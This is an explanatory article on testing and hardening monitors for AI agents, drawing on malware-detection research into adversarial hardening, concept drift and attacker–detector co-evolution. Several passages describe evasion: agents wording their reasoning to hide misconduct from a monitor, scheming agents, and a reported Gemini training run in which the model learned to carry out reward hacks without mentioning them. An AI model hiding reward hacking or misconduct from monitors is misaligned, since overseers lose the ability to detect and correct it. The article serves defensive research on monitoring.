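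*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes tests that could serve as controls for trajectories. The method starts with a correct trajectory and makes it worse in one of nine ways, such as corrupting an argument, inserting a call to a tool that does not exist, or ending the run halfway. A judge then sees both versions and should prefer the original. KC defines the nine changes but reports no results for them. The published results cover one small model judging single responses in four languages, with ten source texts per language. When the two responses swapped places, the model's choice stayed the same in 63% of English cases and 48% of Swahili ones.

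The proposed tests would need some adaptation for safety monitors. Looking up the weather in the wrong city makes a run worse but not unsafe, so a safety monitor should not flag it. The tester would also have to drop the change that edits a tool's result, and replay any altered calls.

### Generating the tests automatically

A fixed list of changes does not suit every monitor. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for completeness. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, have an AI agent read a description of the scoring model and some sample inputs, then propose changes to the text and say how each should affect the score. For a toxicity scorer, one proposal adds an insulting passage to a neutral text. The new score *s*′ should then be no lower than the old score *s*, apart from a small allowance ε for random variation:

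*s*′ ≥ *s* − ε

Relations like this one could be useful for agent monitors that give scores. Such a monitor should not rate a run that leaks 1,000 customer records as safer than an otherwise identical run that leaks ten.

Automatic generation produces many bad tests, so a panel of three language-model judgments checks each one. The proposed change must suit what the scorer is meant to measure (*A*), the generated text must actually make that change (*Z*), and the expected effect must apply to that text (*I*). The share of valid tests is

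P(*A*) × P(*Z* | *A*) × P(*I* | *A*, *Z*) = 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

More than 40% of the tests were therefore invalid, mostly because the proposal was unsuitable or the text did not carry it out. Without the checks, many apparent scorer failures could have been due to faulty tests. Pierazzi and colleagues' framework includes a similar requirement for altered malware, but here only language models enforce it. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human reviewers would provide an independent estimate of the panel's errors.

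The system turned 133 proposed changes into 77 usable groups of tests, 31 of which exposed at least one fault. An older tool with a fixed list of changes produced 21 usable groups, 10 of which exposed faults. The five scorers assessed texts for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity, so these results don't show how well the approach would work on agent trajectories. Each scorer ran only once per input, and a single violation was enough to count a group as exposing a fault, so some of the 31 may reflect random variation larger than the allowance.

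### Average consistency and the worst case

Randomly rewording unsafe runs measures how often a monitor's verdict changes on average, but an adversary looks for one version that works. Suppose each rewording of an unsafe run has an independent 2% chance of changing the verdict to safe. Someone who tries 100 rewordings then has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. If instead every rewording works on 2% of runs and none works on the rest, trying more versions doesn't help. An average of 2% fits both cases, and an adaptive attacker would do better than someone rewording at random.

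*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests safety judges separately under ordinary changes of style and under deliberate attack. Weng and colleagues say their rewordings show only how monitors respond to ordinary differences in the way teams write the same policy, not to adversarial wording.

Searching for the worst case also gives the check that a rewritten run is still unsafe more chances to be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a judge's false positives accumulate as more candidates are generated. If the check wrongly accepts 1% of rewrites that have become harmless, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 such rewrites. The tester would then record a successful evasion, even though the monitor was right to pass that run.

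The right measure depends on who chooses the words. The operator writes the monitor's policy and has no reason to look for the version that works worst, so an average flip rate is a reasonable guide to the monitor's reliability. But the agent writes its own reasoning and final reply, and an agent hiding misconduct could word them carefully. Testing for this requires the worst-case rate on full trajectories that are still harmful after rewriting, and none of the flip rates from these studies can substitute for it.

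## Does training on one kind of evasive sample protect against others?

An operator who finds unsafe runs that a monitor passed will want to train the monitor on them. Researchers call this adversarial hardening. They take samples that fooled a detector, label them correctly, and add them to its training data. This usually helps against more samples of the same kind, but an attacker can switch to another kind. Malware researchers have measured how much protection remains after such a switch, and the amount varies widely.

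### What hardening tries to achieve

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's internal settings, θ, until its average error on the training samples is small. Hardening aims for a small error on the worst altered version of each sample:

minimise over θ the average, over all samples (*x*, *y*), of [ max *L*(*f*_θ(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ ∈ Δ(*x*) ]

Here *y* is the correct label of sample *x*, *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker could make. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the version that the current classifier gets most wrong, and the defender solves the outer minimum by adjusting the classifier to get even that version right.

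In practice, Δ(*x*) covers only the changes the defender thought of, and the inner search seldom finds the worst case. The classifier learns from whatever the search finds, so a weak search does little to harden it.

Researchers approximate this objective in several ways. In continuous adversarial training, they keep generating new altered samples against the classifier as it learns, which takes roughly 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. One-off retraining takes less computation because they alter the training samples only once, add them to the original data and retrain the classifier. However, the new classifier may have weaknesses that those samples do not cover. Adversarial fine-tuning falls between these two methods. Researchers first train the classifier normally, then train it for a period on altered samples only.

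### Cheap samples against realistic attacks

All of these methods need many altered samples, and realistic ones are slow to make. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether unrealistic samples, which are faster to make, would do instead. In their experiments, a realistic sample took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to make as the fastest unrealistic one for the same task. The gap was widest for Windows malware, where changing a list of feature values took 0.002 seconds, while altering a real program and checking in a sandbox that it still worked took 45 seconds. Making 1,500 samples would therefore take three seconds with the first method and about 19 hours with the second.

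They compared three versions of each classifier: one without hardening, one hardened on unrealistic samples and one hardened on the same number of realistic samples. The table shows the share of realistically altered samples that each version still classified correctly. (A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely.)

| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic samples | Realistic samples |
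|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News topics | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 75.35–76.83% | 95.24% |

For text, the unrealistic samples contained misspelled words, and the realistic ones contained synonyms. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelled samples but only 7.3% of the successful synonym samples. The text figures in the table come from a second synonym attack that neither hardened model was trained on, so the comparison is fairly even-handed. Against that attack, training on misspellings produced between 36% and 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Against the attack that had produced the synonym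 training samples, it produced only 12% to 31%. Training on misspellings for 20 passes through the data instead of five did not close the gap. Even the better-hardened models got more than half of the altered texts wrong.

In the botnet experiment, detectors hardened with unrealistic samples caught every realistic sample. None of the unrealistic samples obeyed the known rules for network traffic, for example that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. But the experiment compares two feature-space attacks, because the "realistic" samples were also lists of feature values, made by an attack that respects those rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that altered botnet traffic itself.

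The 100% also counts only botnet samples, so a detector that flags everything would score the same. The paper also reports how often a botnet sample scores higher than a harmless one. For Rbot this was only about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure doesn't show how many false alarms the hardened detectors raise at a given threshold.

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained Windows malware detectors on three sets of unrealistic samples. The share of samples that obeyed the known rules for Windows program features was 0% in one set, 2% in another and 100% in the third. None of these sets made a noticeable difference. The largest change from the unhardened detector was 0.9 points, or about ten programs in a test set of roughly 1,070. Using 6,000 training samples instead of 1,500 did not help either. But training on realistic samples cut the attack success rate from about 24% to 5% and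 slightly raised accuracy on unaltered files.

Obeying the feature rules was therefore not enough. The rule-abiding samples were not cheap, either, at 36 seconds each.

The 95.24% comes from a test with the same attack that produced the realistic training samples. It shows that training on realistic samples protects against other samples from that attack, but not that it protects against a different realistic attack on malware. Of the three tasks, only text included a test with a different realistic attack.

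### Direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different outcomes by comparing how the two kinds of attack move a sample. If δᵤ is the unrealistic change to a sample's numbers and δᵣ the realistic one, their cosine similarity is

cos(δᵤ, δᵣ) = (δᵤ · δᵣ) / (‖δᵤ‖ ‖δᵣ‖)

Similarity in direction is 1 if both changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Size is the distance the sample moved divided by its original distance from the nearest real sample of the class the attacker wants to imitate. A size of 1 means the sample moved a distance equal to that between it and its nearest harmless neighbour.

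| Task | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic | Size, realistic | Effect of unrealistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (two datasets) | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 | Partial protection |
| Botnet traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 | Full protection |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 | None |

The malware row fits their account well. The unrealistic changes pointed in a rather different direction and were tiny, so training on them taught the detector about a region that the realistic attack never visited. (The published standard deviations for two of the malware attacks seem to have changed places. If so, a few extreme programs may account for much of the 42.26.)

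The explanation is weaker for the other two tasks, text and botnet traffic. Their cosine similarities are almost the same, and the sizes match better for text, yet text got only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the synonym samples were more spread out than the misspelled ones, and that both botnet attacks relied most on the same feature. This suggests that the botnet detectors had one dominant weakness that almost any attack would have found, while the text models had many weaknesses.

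The experiments also trained different models in different ways. The text experiment fine-tuned a language model, the botnet experiment trained a neural network continuously, and the malware experiment retrained a set of decision trees once. Any of these differences could have contributed to the results. A stronger test would use one task and change the direction or increase the size of the unrealistic modifications to see whether protection improves.

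Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small batch of unrealistic samples does not help, a larger batch never will, but they tested only up to about four times the original number. Their conclusion still seems sensible as a practical rule, since a small trial takes very little effort.

### Training on one attack and facing another

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) hardened a Windows malware detector against two families of attack and then tested each version against both. One is a feature-space attack that uses full knowledge of the detector. The other alters real programs without changing what they do, using only the detector's score. The table gives averages over five monthly test periods and three false positive rates.

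| Samples used for hardening | Success of large feature-space changes | Success of altered programs | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small feature-space changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Large feature-space changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Altered programs, recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Altered programs, recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

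Hardening a model against one kind of evasive sample did not protect it against the other. In all six versions that Li, Akil and Bertino tried, hardening on feature-space changes left the success rate of altered programs between 10% and 15%. That is indistinguishable from no protection, because the undefended rate varied by about nine points from month to month. Hardening on altered programs did nothing against feature-space changes. They conclude that robustness depends on both the model and the threat.

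The 100% in the last two rows may not be a practical threat, because the feature-space changes need not match any working program. The failure in the other direction is more worrying because it involves real programs, and it agrees with what Dyrmishi and colleagues found for Windows malware.

The second row also shows that protection can fail within one family of changes. Training on small changes cut the success rate of equally small ones to 3.2%, but large changes of the same kind still succeeded three times in four.

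The detector in the last row has the lowest attack success rate but misses most malware. Adding altered versions of older malware to the training data lowered the rate from 5.1% to 3.2%, but the detector then caught only 31.3% of unaltered malware. The attack success rate does not reflect this loss because Li, Akil and Bertino calculated it only on malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught before alteration. This makes the comparison between versions fair but excludes any malware that a version missed from the start. As a rough guide, if an attacker altered 100 malicious programs, the version with the 5.1% rate would catch about 66 and the version with the 3.2% rate about 30.

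### Diversity helps, up to a point

The two attack families in that study have little in common. *REPLICANT* tested an easier kind of transfer, between two attacks that choose from the same set of changes to Android apps but search it differently. One, the greedy method of Pierazzi and colleagues, always picks the change that looks best at the moment, so it tends to produce similar samples. The other learns by trial and error, and the researchers collected every evasive sample it produced while learning, including those from its crude early attempts.

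They hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds with each set of samples, then attacked them with full access. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| Samples used for hardening | Learned attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse, from the learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Narrow, from the greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training on the diverse samples protected detectors better than training on the narrow ones, even against the greedy attack that had produced the narrow samples. Results varied, and the greedy attack still succeeded 51% of the time against one detector hardened on diverse samples. The researchers credit diversity, which is plausible, but their method also collected many variants of each malicious app. Without a comparison using equal numbers of samples, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity.

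Diverse training samples protected detectors against a new way of choosing among familiar changes, but very little against unfamiliar changes. In a further experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the available changes, then gave the attacker the rest in stages. With the original half, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors hardened on the diverse samples it produced. With the full set, it succeeded 91.3% of the time, only slightly less than the 96.1% against detectors hardened on narrow samples.

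Hardening also had a cost on ordinary apps. In the first month of testing, a score combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 100, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with diverse samples and to 77.3 with narrow ones. Over three years, as apps changed, both hardened groups did slightly better on average than the originals. (Whether repeated rounds of hardening can keep up with a changing attacker is a separate matter.)

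### What hardening gained in practice

A laboratory gain may be worth little if real attackers seldom use the tricks in the training data. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) measured both the laboratory gain and its practical value for detecting malicious packages on PyPI, a public repository of shared Python code. In the laboratory, hardening raised their best detector's recall on disguised malicious packages from 24.30% to 86.81% at a false positive rate of 1%, while recall on undisguised ones stayed at about 95%. They generated new test samples against the hardened detector, so it could not simply have memorised them, but they used the same set of disguises as in training.

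They then ran the detector on 122,398 package releases collected from PyPI over 80 days, of which 354 were known to be malicious. The original detector found 242 of these. After hardening with 20% of the available disguised samples, it found 246, but after hardening with all of them, it found 146, a recall of 41.24%. Detectors hardened with the other proportions they tried, from 10% to 90%, found between 220 and 239, also fewer than the original.

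Picking the best of ten proportions on the same data could easily produce a gain of four packages by chance. A later collection, which played no part in that choice, provides better evidence. In that collection, the hardened detector found 153 of 216 malicious releases, and the original found 147. When the researchers added the first collection to the training data, the figures rose to 180 and 167. Hardening therefore seems to have helped in real use, but far less than in the laboratory. One reason is that only about a quarter of the malicious packages the detectors found in the first collection used any of these disguises.

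In the laboratory test, Montaruli and colleagues disguised the malicious packages but not the harmless ones, and their detector's features include signs of disguise. The detector could therefore do well by learning to treat disguise as suspicious. That may be reasonable for software packages, but it is different from learning to recognise the underlying harm, and the difference matters for agent monitors.

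Google's experience with Gmail suggests that hardening a model by training it on evasive samples may not be the best use of a defender's effort. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and choose the right malware scanner, so a misidentified malicious file can go to a scanner that is not designed to catch it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues trained versions of this network on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Each version resisted changes up to about the size it had trained on, but larger changes succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% without hardening to 97% with training on changes of up to 10 bytes, and below 90% with up to 15. Even the smaller loss is serious for a service that handles billions of emails, and the researchers did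 not pursue hardening further.

Google deployed a simpler defence instead. It scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them, and the network is trained on scrambled files. Samples that fool the public version of Magika rarely fool the private one. Even an attacker with 512 practice models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time, whereas changing 13 bytes was enough to succeed 90% of the time against the original. These figures are not fully comparable, because the original attacker had the exact model that Gmail was using. Part of the gain therefore comes from keeping the new model private. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, but it protects only against attackers who practise on copies. Someone who obtained the key or could query the deployed system many times might still succeed.

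### Would a monitor learn the conduct or the style?

Suppose an operator uses one language model to rewrite 1,000 unsafe trajectories so that they look harmless, then trains a monitor to flag them. The monitor might learn to detect the unsafe conduct, such as a leaked file or a skipped check. Or it might learn to detect the rewriting model's style, such as a phrase it often uses or an unusually tidy final reply. If the training data contains no safe trajectories rewritten by the same model, those stylistic features predict the label perfectly, and they are probably easier to learn than the conduct.

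Testing the monitor on a second model's rewrites and on some rewritten safe runs can distinguish these outcomes, but testing it only on more rewrites by the same model cannot. The table shows what a monitor trained on model A's rewrites would do in each case.

| Test trajectory | If it learned unsafe conduct | If it learned model A's style |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, rewritten by A | Flags | Flags |
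| Safe, rewritten by A | Passes | Flags |
| Unsafe, rewritten by B | Flags | Passes |
| Safe, rewritten by B | Passes | Passes |

No published agent study appears to have tested this. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. They built monitors to detect scheming, which here means that an agent deceives people about its actions while pursuing goals they would not want. They tuned the monitors on 2,000 trajectories invented by language models, then tested them on 7,500 runs in which three agent models worked in real software environments. Automatic checks confirmed whether the agent had completed its secret harmful task.

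The tuning carried over to real runs. The monitors that did best on the two sets of invented trajectories scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the real runs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.1 and perfect detection scores 1. They had evidently picked up something more general than the style of the invented data, though the tuning consisted only of choosing the best of 15 written instructions and three monitor models, which leaves little room for learning a style. When Storf and colleagues refined the instructions further, results on the real runs mostly stayed the same or got worse. After reading the refined instructions and the monitors' mistakes, they suspect that the extra tuning fitted the instructions to quirks of the invented data.

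Something besides quirks may also limit these monitors, because one tuned on 1,000 runs from the real environments scored 0.81, no better than the others. In a small trial, Storf and colleagues trained a monitor's internal settings on the invented trajectories, as hardening would, and found no significant gain over choosing good instructions. They suggest paraphrasing and style transfer to improve the training data, but did not test either. The unsafe runs also had not been rewritten to look harmless.

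*ATBench* addresses the same worry about generated data. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 trajectories from their generator and tested it on R-Judge, whose records came from other sources. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. They take this as evidence that the model learned real patterns of risk rather than traces of the generator. The gain is good evidence that the model learned more than traces, but part of it could come from practice at the task itself, such as learning where people draw the line between safe and unsafe. All the training data came from one generator, and none of it was adversarial.

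Some evidence suggests that models can learn more from trajectories than the actions they record. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained an agent, not a monitor, on generated trajectories that included hostile actions such as shutting down another agent's process. In later tests, the rate at which the agent leaked confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%, and some increase remained even when every hostile action was removed from the training data. Similar trajectories that were harmless from the start still produced about half the full increase, raising the rate to 15.5%. The size of the effect also depended somewhat on which model wrote the harmless trajectories. A monitor learns a different task and may respond differently, but these results make it risky to assume that a model trained on trajectories learns only from the actions in them.

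The malware results give reason to doubt that training a monitor on one rewriting model's output would protect it against another model's rewrites, because this resembles hardening a detector on narrow samples. Using several rewriting models would add variety, but if they all disguise the same few kinds of misconduct in similar ways, the monitor could remain as vulnerable to a new method as the Android detectors were to unfamiliar changes. Consistency training of guard models also carried over only partly to new styles.

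## What happens when detector and attacker keep adapting?

A hardened detector stays fixed until operators retrain it, but the harmful inputs it meets keep changing. Malware authors alter their programs to evade detection and for ordinary reasons, such as adding a function. Researchers call this change in inputs concept drift. Accuracy usually falls as drift builds up, so operators retrain their detectors on newer samples, and some attackers then adapt to the new version.

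### A year of drift

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) measured the decline on BODMAS, a public collection of dated Windows programs. They trained a classifier on the static features of programs that had appeared by September 2019, then tested it, unchanged, on programs from each of the next 12 months. Over that year, a score combining precision and recall fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

Saul and colleagues also wrote a second detector that uses dynamic features. The language model Gemini 3 Pro read sandbox records of what each training sample did and wrote rules to spot harmful behaviour. They kept a rule only if it flagged no harmless program from the training month, and the language model decided unclear cases.

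The table compares the two detectors in the first and last test months. A family is a group of malicious programs with a common origin. Each overall rate is the average of the rates for known and new families, weighted by their share of that month's malware.

| | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malware from families not in the training data | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Static classifier, known families missed | 3.6% | 15.3% |
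| Static classifier, new families missed | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Static classifier, missed overall | 5.2% | 17.1% |
| Behaviour rules, missed overall | 6.1% | 5.4% |

Most of the static classifier's decline came from known malware families rather than new ones. Its overall miss rate rose by about 12 percentage points, and known families accounted for more than nine of those points. The classifier had trained on earlier members of these families but missed many of the later ones.

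The behaviour rules held up much better. Saul and colleagues suggest this is because a malware author can easily change a file's static features, even by accident during a routine update, whereas changing what the program does may require a new technique. The rules mostly missed programs with nearly empty sandbox records, for instance because the program had crashed or detected the sandbox.

### Why the dates in a test matter

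If a tester shuffles all 13 months together and picks the training and test files at random, the training set will include files from September 2020. The classifier then learns about nearly every new family, and the latest versions of the old ones, before the test begins. A deployed classifier never has this advantage. In October 2019, the static classifier missed half of the malware from new families but less than 4% of the malware from known ones, so a random split can hide a large weakness by making new families known.

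Saul and colleagues mention an earlier detector that scored 99% on BODMAS without separating training and test files by date. That detector also used a different method, so the mixed dates may not account for the whole gap between its 99% and their own classifier's results.

Sorting the files by date doesn't fully solve the problem if the detector uses a language model. The malware in BODMAS dates from 2020 or earlier, while Gemini 3's training data runs to January 2025, so the model may have read about the "future" malware in the test. To check this, Saul and colleagues collected malware from 2026, wrote new rules from 4,307 samples and tested them on another 589. Recall was 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% on BODMAS.

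This is good evidence that the rules don't depend on memorised samples, but weaker evidence that they resist drift, because both groups of samples came from 2026 and the study does not describe separating them by date. The new collection also had no harmless files, so it can't show whether false positives stayed low. Tests of agent monitors have a similar problem with dates when a monitor's underlying model is newer than the test set.

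### Where the delay enters

To keep up with drift, an operator has to collect new samples, label them, retrain the detector and deploy the new version. Labelling is often the slowest step. Joyce and colleagues, for example, waited at least 30 days before accepting that a file was harmless.

Suppose labels take 30 days to arrive and the operator retrains every 30 days. The newest training sample is then 30 days old when a new version goes live and 60 days old just before the next version replaces it. Retraining every day would reduce the maximum age to 31 days, but the sample would still be 30 days old when each version goes live, because labels would take just as long to arrive.

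Attackers can adapt before this cycle starts. A 2015 study by Graziano and colleagues, cited by Saul and colleagues, found that malware developers often submit early drafts to public scanning services, read the results and revise the program until nothing flags it. Defenders can't collect the finished version until it appears, and by then its author has already tested it against many of the detectors it will face.

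Labelling also takes expert time. When Saul and colleagues retrained their static classifier every month with a random 1% of the previous month's files, correctly labelled, average recall rose from 93.6% to 95.8%. In their collection, 1% is about 66 files a month, which an expert could label. But Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malicious files a day in 2025, and 1% of those would be 45,000 a day. The experiment doesn't show whether a large operator would need that many labels or far fewer.

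Behavioural detection has a different drawback, which is the computing needed to run each file. Running each of those 4.5 million files in a sandbox for five minutes would keep about 15,600 sandboxes busy around the clock. Trident, the combined system the paper is named after, takes a majority vote among the static classifier, the behaviour rules and the language model. It scored 0.975 in both the first and last months without retraining, but it needs a sandbox record for every file.

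### Retraining only when something has changed

Retraining on a fixed schedule wastes effort in quiet periods and may react too slowly in busy ones. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies: never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when an automatic alarm detects drift. Its 400 experiments covered four kinds of classifier, 20 combinations of malware families, and three kinds of alarm.

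Retraining in response to an alarm was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining at regular intervals. It also required far fewer retrained models than regular retraining, which makes it attractive for an operator with limited computing power.

The most reliable alarm would track the detector's errors, but counting errors requires labels, which are seldom available in time. All three alarms therefore look for changes in the samples themselves. The one that generally did best learns a boundary around the bulk of the older samples, then checks how many newer ones fall outside it:

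*r* = number outside / number inside

If 5 of 100 samples fall outside, *r* is about 0.05. If 20 do, *r* is 0.25, and a rise like that suggests the classifier is out of date.

Such an alarm can be wrong in both directions. A popular new software tool could shift the samples without causing any errors, while malware that closely imitates ordinary software could cause many errors and barely move *r*. The alarm also saves mainly computation. Once it sounds, the operator still has to wait for recent samples to be labelled.

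### Attacks on the alarm

Some operators use drift detection to choose which files a person should inspect. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied such a system in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. A classifier labels every new file, a drift detector ranks the files by how unusual they are, and an analyst examines the top *k*. In most of their experiments, *k* was 500, which is about 8% of the 6,212 new Windows programs in one of their collections.

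A malicious file gets through this system only if the classifier passes it and the drift detector leaves it out of the top *k*. The attack success rate for the whole system is therefore

P(classifier passes the file and analyst does not see it)

which can be much lower than the rate for the classifier alone. Yang and colleagues found cases in which changes that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the drift detector, because the two models have different designs and purposes. But the drift detector is a trained model too, so an attacker can also target it.

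Retraining creates another opening. If the operator adds the most unusual new files to the training set, and anyone can upload files to the services that supply them, an attacker can influence what the next version learns. Correct labels don't rule this out, because a file can be harmless, correctly labelled and still misleading. (Yang and colleagues altered feature values, not programs, though they limited themselves to changes that they considered possible in a working file.)

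Choosing some files for review at random is a simple precaution, because a file can't lower its chance of selection by looking ordinary. It may also reduce accuracy only slightly. According to Saul and colleagues, the BODMAS study found that retraining on randomly chosen files worked about as well as more complex selection methods. Random review won't catch most attacks directly, though, because analysts who check 1% of files miss about 99% of those that evade the classifier.

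### A laboratory in which both sides change

Most evasion studies test attacks against a detector that does not change during the test. They can show that an attacker could beat that version, but not what would happen after the defender responded.

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built both self-adapting malware and a defence that searched for it and shut it down, and ran them on an isolated network of virtual machines. Luo judged each variant by what happened on the machines, such as how long it survived and whether it completed its tasks. This is a strong test of whether a variant still works, because one that evades the defence by doing nothing does not count as a success.

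The results depended on the defence. A blacklist of known threats raised no alerts in any of 12 test conditions, so the malware was under no pressure to change. When Luo switched to a detector that looks for unusual patterns of behaviour, the defence eliminated all nine variants it faced. But in the fourth generation, one variant survived all three of its runs, completed its tasks and went undetected through six searches.

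The blacklist result shows why a lack of adaptation by attackers is hard to interpret. The detector may be robust, or it may be too weak to give them a reason to adapt. A good score against one opponent also guarantees little. In the later rounds, Luo's behavioural detector caught the main version of the malware 93% of the time, with a false positive rate of 3.84%, but selection still produced a variant that it missed.

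The study is small, however. Three survivals in three runs are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 29%. Luo, the sole author, built both the malware and the defence, so choices on one side may have suited the other. The surviving variant emerged only after a redesign let selection adjust two previously fixed settings. The search was therefore not entirely blind, although *Whetstones* presents the variant as evidence that blind selection found the weaknesses that an analysis of the detector had predicted. Four generations are also too few to show whether the contest would settle down, or which side would be ahead if it did.

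### Fresh attackers against frozen detectors

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) simulated a larger contest in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*. In an information operation, a state or other organisation uses social media accounts to influence opinion while hiding who is behind them. Detectors learn from campaigns that platforms have already removed, and they often do badly on new ones.

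The simulated accounts copied the posting habits of real Twitter campaigns. At each step, an account chose the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. The detector read the account's history one post at a time and decided whether to flag the account, pass it or keep watching. It lost twice as many points for passing a campaign account as for flagging an ordinary one.

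Tian and Rizoiu set up ten such contests, which differed in how the accounts started and what their goals were. In nine, the accounts and a detector took turns training against each other, while in the tenth only the detector learned. Each side sometimes trained against an older version of its opponent, so that it could still handle tactics the opponent had dropped. Tian and Rizoiu then froze the accounts from all ten contests and trained one final detector on them, from easiest to hardest to catch.

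The final detector missed 15% of adaptive accounts, compared with 43% for a detector trained only on the archived campaigns. Its false positive rate was 10%, compared with 12%. But the final detector had been trained on these same accounts, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to it.

In a more demanding test, Tian and Rizoiu froze four detectors and trained new attackers against each one. Each attacker started from one of three sets of behaviors and trained for 100 rounds. The table gives the range of miss rates across the three starting points.

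| How the detector was trained | Original attackers | Fresh attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.28–0.46 | 0.52–0.81 |
| Against one type of adaptive attacker | 0.19–0.33 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Against all ten sets of accounts, random order | 0.17–0.22 | 0.26–0.37 |
| Against all ten sets of accounts, easiest first | 0.12–0.16 | 0.18–0.23 |

The worst-case miss rate was therefore 0.81 for the archive-trained detector and 0.23 for the best of the others. Fresh attackers needed 14 to 41 rounds to get past the archive-trained detector more than half the time. None did so against the best detector within the 100 rounds.

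A fresh attacker is the right final test because an old opponent has adapted to an old detector. Let *M*(*d*, *q*) be the miss rate of detector *d* against attacker *q*, and let *q*₀ be the attacker that *d* trained against. Then

*M*(*d*, *q*₀) ≤ max over *q* of *M*(*d*, *q*)

A detector's miss rate against its training opponent can only match or understate the worst case. It can be much lower, because training specifically reduces misses against that opponent. The detector in the second row missed 19% of accounts of the type it had trained against. It missed 31% when facing a fresh attacker with the same starting habits, and 64% when facing one with different starting habits.

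Even 0.23 is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a longer search might have found a stronger attack and all the attackers chose from the same few options for emotion, posting type and timing. A new attacker with options unfamiliar to the detector could do much better, as the Android hardening experiments showed. A 10% false positive rate would also be far too high for a platform where nearly all accounts are genuine.

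The fresh attackers had an unrealistic advantage because they were rewarded only for evading the detector. An account can evade detection partly by becoming less effective. In the original contests, one group of accounts trained only to evade waited longer between posts and retweeted less, which made them look more like ordinary users. Their predicted engagement per post did not fall, but fewer posts could still mean a smaller audience. When Tian and Rizoiu rewarded accounts for both evasion and engagement, two of the three groups lost 12 percentage points of their gain in evasion, and the third lost three. A test that counts every evasive account as a success may therefore overstate the threat, as a malware test does when it counts broken programs.

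Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether the detector had merely learned the style of the language model that wrote the simulated accounts' posts. They had the same model rewrite the genuine users' posts, much as a tester might rewrite safe trajectories, and the main results changed by at most two percentage points.

### When the developer trains the monitored model

An antivirus company can retrain its detector but has no control over how attackers write malware. An AI developer can train both the monitor and the model it watches. Training the model can reduce misconduct, but it can also teach the model to hide misconduct from the monitor.

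During training, a model may learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

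According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; main passage quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), the model's use of hacking-related words fell by 61% during training. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the model's words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

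If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell by much more, 61%, which is possible because a model can mention a hack briefly or at length.

In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But both findings come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

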